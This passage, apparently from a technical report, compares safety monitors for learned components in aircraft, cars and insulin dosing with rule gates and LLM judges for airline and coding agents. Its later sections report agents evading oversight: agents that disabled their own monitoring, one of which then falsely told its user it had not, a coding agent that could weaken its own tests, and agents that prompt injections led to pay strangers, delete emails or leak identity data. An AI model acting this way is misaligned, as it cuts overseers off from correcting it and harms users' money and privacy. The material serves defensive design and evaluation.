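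Of the three monitors, only the operating-domain monitor is fully hand-written. It takes the aircraft's position and angles from other sensors and checks that they fit a normal approach. For example, the aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, within 4 degrees to either side, and banked by no more than 10 degrees. The intended operating domain also excludes fog and rain, but the monitor couldn't test for them because the data set has no weather information.

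The unfamiliar-input monitor measures an image's brightness, colour saturation, randomness and number of edges. It rejects the image if any of these is more extreme than in nearly all the training images. People chose the four properties, but the limits were learned from the training images. The model-output monitor also learns its limits from training. It stores the ranges of values that the network's last layer produced for correct detections, and rejects a detection whose values fall outside them.

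The last two columns of the next table show the share of the network's errors that each monitor caught and the share of all images it rejected. Both were calculated from the study's results.

| Monitor | Hand-written? | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors caught | Images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Operating domain | yes | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 22.8% | 20.5% |
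| Unfamiliar input | partly | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 20.3% | 19.1% |
| Model output | no | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 19.8% | 10.6% |
| All three | partly | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 48.0% | 40.8% |

Together, the monitors caught about half of the errors, with an availability cost of about 0.3. Dario and colleagues see this as evidence that the monitors complement each other, but acknowledge that the availability cost is too high for safety-critical systems.

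The three monitors together rejected 40.8% of the images and caught about half of the errors. Rejecting the same share of images at random would catch about 40.8% of the errors, so the monitors did only slightly better than chance. The hand-written monitor caught 22.8% of the errors, compared with 20.5% expected by chance, and the difference could be luck. Only the model-output monitor clearly beat random rejection, catching nearly twice as many errors. Combining the three monitors helped about as much as it would if they were unrelated, so they overlap no less than one would expect.

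The operating-domain monitor is meant to detect when the aircraft has left a normal approach, not to predict the network's errors. An airline may want the network switched off outside a normal approach even when the network happens to find the runway, because nobody has shown that it works there. Those rejections count against the monitor in this study, but a regulator might not count them. A fairer test would measure how often the monitor correctly detects that the aircraft has left the approach.

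Dario and colleagues then corrupted the images with noise, blur, fog or excessive brightness. They left the position data unchanged, so the hand-written monitor could not react. With mild noise, the unfamiliar-input monitor caught every error, but only by rejecting 99.8% of the images. With a medium level of frosted blur, it caught only about 16% of the errors. The model-output monitor did worst under the strongest noise, as did the network. The network was wrong in 81.6% of those images, and the monitor caught about 6% of the errors. A monitor that uses the network's internal values is exposed to the same disturbance as the network.

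The study scores each image separately, so it doesn't show how many landings a pilot would have to take over. A system that processes many images during one approach could tolerate some rejections, but not if they all came within the same ten seconds.

### When the driver improves and the monitor gets worse

Engineers who know a monitor's coverage $c$ might want to use it to predict accidents. If the learned component creates hazards at a rate $h$, the accident rate is

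$$r = h(1 - c).$$

Measuring $h$ and $c$ separately takes much less testing than measuring $r$ directly. If $c$ stayed the same after an update, engineers would only have to measure $h$ again. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, SAFECOMP 2022) tested whether $c$ stays the same.

Terrosi and colleagues trained a neural network to drive a simulated car by trial and error, and saved five versions along the way. They tested all five with the same monitor, hand-written code that used a separate lidar to track obstacles and brake in an emergency. Each version first drove up to 2,400 trips without the monitor. The researchers then repeated each recorded trip exactly, but allowed the monitor to brake in the last two seconds before a crash. This showed whether the monitor would have prevented each crash. The next table compares the second and fifth versions.

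| | Normal traffic: second version | Normal traffic: fifth version | Twice the vehicles: second version | Twice the vehicles: fifth version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes per 100 km, no monitor | 50 | 29 | 69 | 51 |
| Monitor's coverage | 76% | 57% | 75% | 60% |
| Crashes per 100 km, with monitor | 12.0 | 12.5 | 17.3 | 20.4 |

Further training made the network itself much safer, but the car with the monitor became slightly more dangerous. In normal traffic, the network learned to avoid 21 crashes per 100 km, but the monitor would have prevented almost all of them anyway. The crash rate with the monitor rose from 12.0 to 12.5 per 100 km in normal traffic, which could be chance, but it rose at all four levels of traffic that Terrosi and colleagues tested. Combining the old coverage with the new network's crash rate would have predicted an average of 10.7 crashes per 100 km, when the true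 average was 17.4.

Coverage depends on the mix of hazards as well as on the monitor. Suppose a monitor stops 90% of easy hazards, such as drifting slowly towards a parked car, and 20% of hard ones, such as turning into the path of a fast vehicle. If a network creates 80 easy hazards and 20 hard ones, the monitor stops 76 of 100. After more training, the network creates only 20 easy hazards but 30 hard ones. The monitor now stops 24 of 50, so its coverage has fallen from 76% to 48% with no change to its code. Accidents have risen from 24 to 26, even though the network creates half as many hazards.

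Terrosi and colleagues don't claim that this is common. They studied one network, in one simulator, at a stage when it still crashed every few kilometres. The network's first version did much worse than its fifth, with or without the monitor, so training helped overall. The design of the experiment also made it impossible for the monitor to cause a crash. The monitor raised false alerts in 0.4% to 1% of the time steps without a hazard, or between two and six a minute at ten steps a second, and some of these could have led to a rear-end collision. Still, one example is enough to show that coverage can't be assumed to carry over to the next version. Guerin and colleagues likewise say that their three figures apply only to the model and operating domain they tested.

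### Hazards chosen by the people who wrote the rules

The mix of hazards matters just as much when researchers choose it themselves. AgentSpec's household rules, for example, did far better in their developers' tests than in RoboSafe's. RoboSafe's developers had no reason to write the best possible rules for a competitor, so the rules' actual coverage may lie between the two results.

Reddy and colleagues measured a similar effect in their own study. Their gates raised gpt-4o-mini's success by 12.4 percentage points over all 50 airline tasks, and by 30.0 points on eight tasks chosen because they contained many forbidden changes. An airline that wants to predict the gates' effect for its own customers needs to know how often those customers ask for forbidden changes. Reddy and colleagues say that a cleaner test would be to freeze the gates and then try them on new tasks.

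Scoring can introduce the same problem when the same rules block calls and define violations, as in SOTERIA's tests. Yu and colleagues partly avoided this by scoring their model-written rules against a separate reference version of the airline's policy. Without the rules, 66.3% of the agent's database changes violated the policy; with them, 2.6% did. This is better evidence, but the 66.3% depends heavily on how one clause about customer confirmation is read. If one confirmation may cover several changes, the figure is 36.8%.

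Another option is to use a test that someone else built. Zhang and colleagues had built the environments for their main results, so they also tried their gate on the airline benchmark, which they had not built. Ten conversations in that benchmark succeeded without the gate and failed with it. In six of them, the gate never refused anything, so it can't have caused the failure. Comparing only success rates would have counted all ten against the gate.

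Fault injection is harder to hand over to outsiders because it requires access to the system's internal signals. Testers can at least start from possible harms rather than the rules. Hong and colleagues did this when they needed a policy for the medical records assistant. They used STPA, an established hazard analysis method that looks for ways a system's actions could lead to harm. A list made this way can include harms that no rule covers, so a set of rules can score badly on it.

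### Rare failures in real use

Testing checks in real use avoids relying on invented hazards, but missed failures are hard to find because they are mixed in with all the other outputs that passed. False blocks are easier to find because a check records every output it rejects, and engineers can review those. Yu and colleagues looked for false blocks by running new rules over recorded conversations in which the agent had succeeded without them. One draft rule would have refused 95.9% of the calls to one tool in those conversations, so it was plainly wrong.

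A random sample of passed outputs will reveal missed failures if they are fairly common. In the example with 1,000 outputs, 920 passed the check and 40 of those were harmful, so a reviewer who examined 100 of the 920 would find about four harmful ones. An airline could review a sample of its agent's passed cancellations this way every week. If only one passed output in 100,000 is harmful, the reviewer would have to examine about 300,000 to have a 95% chance of finding one.

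If a system has no failures in $n$ trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. To show that its cars have fewer than one fatal accident per 100 million miles, a company would therefore need about 300 million miles of driving without a fatal accident.

The same arithmetic applies to clinical trials, which have far less data. The University of Virginia has planned a trial in which 50 people use an insulin-dosing network for four weeks each, or 1,400 days in total. Even if nobody has a serious event, the true rate could be one every 467 days of use, or almost 80 a year for every 100 users.

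Measuring a check's coverage takes fewer miles than measuring deaths, but it still requires enough hazards to test the check on. To show that a check stops at least 99% of hazards, it must stop about 300 in a row. If the network creates a hazard every 100,000 miles, that takes 30 million miles, or five months for a fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 200 miles a day. If the company installs a new network during that time, the mix of hazards may change, and engineers have to restart the count.

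## Which conditions carry over to LLM agents

The short rules in the physical cases worked well when five conditions held. The learned component had few outputs, such as one steering torque or one insulin dose. The harm depended on measurable quantities, and the check had its own measurement of them. The fallback was usually safe, and the learned component could not change the check. LLM agents meet some of these conditions better than cars do, and hardly meet others at all.

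| Condition | Airline booking agent | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Few outputs | mostly holds, since only six tools change records | fails if the agent has a command line |
| Measurable harm | holds for money, dates and counts, but not for text | holds for spending and files changed, but not for whether the code is right |
| Independent measurement | holds for anything in the airline's database | holds for test results if the agent can't edit the tests |
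| Safe fallback | usually holds before the first change to a booking | usually holds for files with a saved earlier version |
| Check out of reach | easy to arrange | hard if the agent maintains the system that contains the check |

### Limits on amounts, counts and rates

Where harm grows with an amount, physical rules translate directly. The ten airline rules that Yu and colleagues compiled with NOMOS include a maximum of five passengers and three gift cards per reservation. A spending cap can work like the cap on active insulin. If $r$ is a proposed refund and $r_i$ are the refunds from the past 24 hours, the rule is

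$$r + \sum_i r_i \le R.$$

The rule adds up the refunds because an agent can repeat a permitted one.

Yu and colleagues' tests with hidden malicious instructions include two cases where such caps would have helped. In one, the user had only asked a question, but the agent made four payments of $10,000 each. The rules allowed them because the money went to payees the account had dealt with before. A daily cap of $5,000 would have stopped all four. In the other, the agent deleted 13 of the user's emails. A cap of three deletions per task would have saved ten. However, a user who wanted to clear out 200 old newsletters would then have to approve the other 197 deletions.

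Limiting how fast an agent can act gives a person time to react, as openpilot's steering limits do, but it is much less useful if nobody is watching. If an agent can delete at most one file every ten seconds, it can delete 12 in the two minutes an operator might need to notice and stop it. Without the limit, it could delete thousands.

Even a rough limit on steering commands gives some protection, because a command slightly above the limit is only slightly more dangerous than one just below it. But many of an agent's outputs, such as account numbers, aren't amounts. Changing one digit of an account number can send the money to a stranger, so a rule has to check that the number exactly matches a record.

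The meaning of an email has no physical counterpart. In another of Yu and colleagues' tests, the user asked the agent to email a certain address, and hidden instructions led it to send the user's passport and credit card numbers there. The policy allowed the agent to send such details to any address the user had named, so the email broke no rule. A cap on the number of emails wouldn't have prevented the leak, because the agent sent all the details in a single email.

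### Facts the agent can't supply

Emergency braking worked far better in simulation when it had its own distance reading. NOMOS applies the same principle to agents. It stores facts only from tool call results and the user's messages, never from the agent's own statements. If hidden text leads the agent to conclude that the user has approved a transfer, the stored facts stay the same however often the agent repeats the claim.

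Of the two permitted sources, the user's message is good evidence of what the user wants but not of when they booked, so the booking date has to come from the database.

NOMOS turns a written policy into rules in four steps:

1. Code splits the policy into clauses.
2. A language model turns each clause into candidate rules. It can only choose from a fixed list of conditions that people have prepared, such as "the cabin is basic economy". It does this five times, and a rule needs a majority to survive.
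3. Code compares each candidate with the tools' definitions, and repairs or rejects rules that can't work, such as one that reads a detail the tool doesn't take.
4. Code writes out the surviving rules, each with the policy sentence it came from.

For the airline, this reduced 79 candidates to ten rules, mostly by merging duplicates. A decision then takes about three microseconds and needs no model. With the rules, an agent's chance of solving the same airline task in all three attempts rose from 23% to 37%.

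Yu and colleagues also tested NOMOS on AgentDojo, the benchmark with instructions hidden in the data an agent reads. The main rule there blocks actions on any target the user hasn't named, such as an account or web address. It still allows payments to anyone the account has paid before.

| AgentDojo setting | Successful attacks, no gate | Successful attacks, NOMOS | Harmless tasks completed, no gate | Harmless tasks completed, NOMOS |
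|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% | 0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Office work | 7.3% | 0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |
| Team chat | 70.5% | 0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |

In banking, the agent tried to do what the attacker wanted in 122 of the 288 attacks, and the gate blocked it every time, so the zero isn't due to a cautious agent. But the gate made the team chat agent almost useless. A typical request there is to summarise an article that a colleague posted, so the agent has to open a link that the user never named, and the rule can't distinguish that link from an attacker's.

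AgentDojo has no written policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote their own, and they designed parts of NOMOS with these attacks in mind. The results are therefore stronger evidence that such rules can work than that they would stop new attacks.

Some of the compiled rules were also wrong. One blocked customers with basic economy tickets from upgrading their cabin, which the airline allows as long as the flights stay the same. The hand-written rules the study used to count violations contain the same mistake, so the error could not show up in that count. The travel policy allowed only calendar events that the user had asked for, but another compiled rule checked only whether the user had asked for any change at all. Because one user had asked for an email, the rule let the agent add a calendar event that an attacker wanted.

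Records can also be wrong. Yu and colleagues point out that an attacker could become a known payee by sending a small payment to the user's account, which would be a shared-input failure. AgentDojo's attacks can't create new records, so the tests don't measure how well NOMOS would handle such an attack.

A coding agent can directly change the evidence used to check its work. If the rule is "publish only if the tests pass", an agent that writes both the program and its tests can make the tests pass by weakening them. The check is independent only if it runs a copy of the tests that the agent can't edit.

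### When refusing does harm

comma's premise that doing nothing is always safe fits a single cancellation quite well, because the customer keeps the ticket and can call the airline. It fits much less well in the middle of a task. Suppose an agent moves a customer to another flight by cancelling the old booking and making a new one. If a gate allows the cancellation and then blocks the new booking, the customer has no seat. If the agent books first and the gate blocks the cancellation, the customer has paid twice.

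The same problem can be worse for a coding agent. If a check stops it after it has converted half of a customer database to a new format, both the old program and the new one may fail. Database transactions prevent this by making either all of a set of changes or none of them, and an agent's software can use them where the tools support them. Otherwise, the gate should test the whole plan before the first step and put irreversible actions last.

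Jin, Jiao and Tong list deleting, overwriting, sending and publishing among such actions in *Agentao* (2026), which describes software for running agents. Their safeguards include asking for confirmation, allowing cancellation where possible, and refusing to act when a check can't finish. These safeguards are sensible, but the paper describes a design and offers no formal guarantee of safety.

A refusal can also prompt the agent to do something worse. In one of Yu and colleagues' tests, the user asked the agent to delete file 11. The gate blocked the deletion, and the agent then deleted file 1. The gate allowed this because it misread the "1" in a numbered list in the user's message as a file name. As in the Cruise crash, the harm came from what the system did after the first failure. A test that only checked whether the gate stopped the original action would have missed it.

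An agent can also fail by giving up too early. τ²-bench includes a telecom company whose agent helps customers fix their phones. *Think Before You Act* describes a check that runs before this agent hands a customer over to a person, and sends the agent back if it has skipped a troubleshooting step. With this check and others on changes to records, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 80.7% of the tasks in all three runs, compared with 39.5% without those checks. All eight agents tested improved, but the gain disappeared for the one agent also tested with a different model playing the customer, so the size of the effect may depend on how customers behave. The developers did not use the handover check for the airline, where it would have questioned 26% of the handovers in conversations that ended well.

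A fair test of a gate should therefore count unfinished work as a failure. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this for an online shop. A simulated customer keeps pressing for something the policy forbids, changes tactics after each refusal, and in many tasks finally asks for something the policy allows. The agent fails if it grants the forbidden request, or if the earlier pressure leads it to refuse the permitted one. Two existing defences reduced failures by only 8% to 9% on average.

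### Keeping the check out of the agent's reach

openpilot's panda is a separate microcontroller, and the neural network can't rewrite its limits. A booking agent can be just as well separated from its gate, because it has tools for reservations and none for editing the gate's code. A coding agent may have permission to change the very software that monitors it.

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its agents had weakened their own safety monitoring. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), an agent working on a repair turned off automatic alerts to the security team. It had earlier been told not to send messages while searching the company's chat system, and treated this as a reason to suppress the alerts. The other agent, while moving a program to a new system, removed its connection to the monitor to match a reference version,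 then falsely told the user that it hadn't.

OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) adds that the company didn't consider these its most severe incidents. Both agents were doing routine coding work, so a company can't rely on a hostile agent or a suspicious-looking task as a warning sign.

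The general, long-standing remedy is to run the check under an account that the agent can't write to and to require a person's approval for any change to the check. The monitor can also send regular "heartbeat" signals, like those in aerospace, to a separate program that pauses the agent if the signals stop. Without this pause, people could mistake undelivered alerts for a lack of problems.

Separation protects a check but doesn't improve it. A gate that tests one action at a time still misses harm that builds up over many actions. OpenAI has built a monitor that reviews everything an agent has done so far for signs that the agent is getting around a restriction. No short rule can do that, so the monitor has to be learned.

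### Learned judges where the rules run out

The case for a learned judge is that many rules depend on what people said. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, divide the airline's policy into 43 requirements and find that 29 of them (67%) can't be checked from the tool call alone. This is compatible with Hong and colleagues' finding that code can enforce 82% of the same policy, because code can use more than the tool call. Ordinary code can check ten of the 29 by looking at the airline's records. The other 19 depend on the conversation, such as whether the agent offered insurance. Code can enforce some of these too, for example by asking the customer directly for confirmation.

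PolicyGuard is a second language model that reads the whole conversation before each change to a record. It also receives the policy and a checklist for the tool, then either allows the call or explains what is missing. The code guards can look up records but can't read the conversation. The next table shows the share of the 50 airline tasks that agents solved in all four runs.

| Agent | No check | Code guards | PolicyGuard |
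|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

When the three agents are combined, the gain over no check is too large to be chance. Nearly all of it came from the 24 tasks where the agent should refuse, and with PolicyGuard all three agents got all of these right in every run. The code guards did badly because they blocked over 70% of attempted changes. That is a fault of these particular guards, since the cancellation gate that Reddy and colleagues tested was right every time it fired.

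A separate judge also seems to help. GPT-5.4 solved 50% of the tasks when it reviewed its own calls with the same policy and checklist, compared with 58% with PolicyGuard. The difference is four tasks, so it could be due to chance.

PolicyGuard added about one cent to the cost of a conversation. The delay is a bigger drawback, at 13 to 45 seconds per task on average. A customer changing a flight might accept this, but such a judge is too slow to check steering commands.

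The judge's mistakes show why records matter. In one case, it accepted the agent's claim that a $200 gift card would cover a $192 fare difference, although the card's balance was too low. The booking tool caught the error, but a more permissive tool would not have. In another case, the judge rejected a customer's reply, "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead", because it wasn't the single word "yes". The agent solved that task in all four runs without PolicyGuard and in only one with it.

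Yu and colleagues rebuilt a judge of this kind and compared it with NOMOS. Task success was about the same, but conversations took 74% longer with the judge. When they replaced the judge's model with a smaller one that runs on a company's own computers, the share of tasks solved in all five runs fell to 16%, compared with 32% for NOMOS. Each team found that its own method did at least as well as the other's, so an independent group needs to repeat the comparison.

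*Think Before You Act* uses a cheaper judge, a model that gives probabilities for fixed answers to prepared questions instead of writing text. The check counts an answer as "no" only if the probability of "yes" is 5% or less. With GPT-4.1 as the booking agent, this judge cost about a sixth of a cent per task, compared with 2.3 cents for GPT-4.1 as the judge. The agent's success rate was about 70% with either judge.

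Cheaper judges don't help if nobody has prepared a question that would catch the error. In a sample of 260 proposed changes, 101 were wrong, and 42 of those passed every question. The questions covered the airline's policy but not the customer's request, so a change that booked a permitted flight on the wrong day could pass them all.

An LLM judge can also get plain facts wrong. Yu and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to review 160 changes that their hand-written rules had already assessed, and its verdicts differed from the rules' on 77. In 30 of these cases, the records showed that the judge was wrong. For example, it counted bookings made 23 hours earlier as past a 24-hour deadline. The rules were wrong in three cases. Most of the rest were questions of interpretation, such as whether one "yes" from the customer covers several changes.

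Code is therefore better suited to checking dates and amounts, and an LLM judge to questions about what people said or meant. If the judge can add blocks but not remove them, a customer who gets it to accept a false booking date still can't bypass the rule that reads the date from the database.
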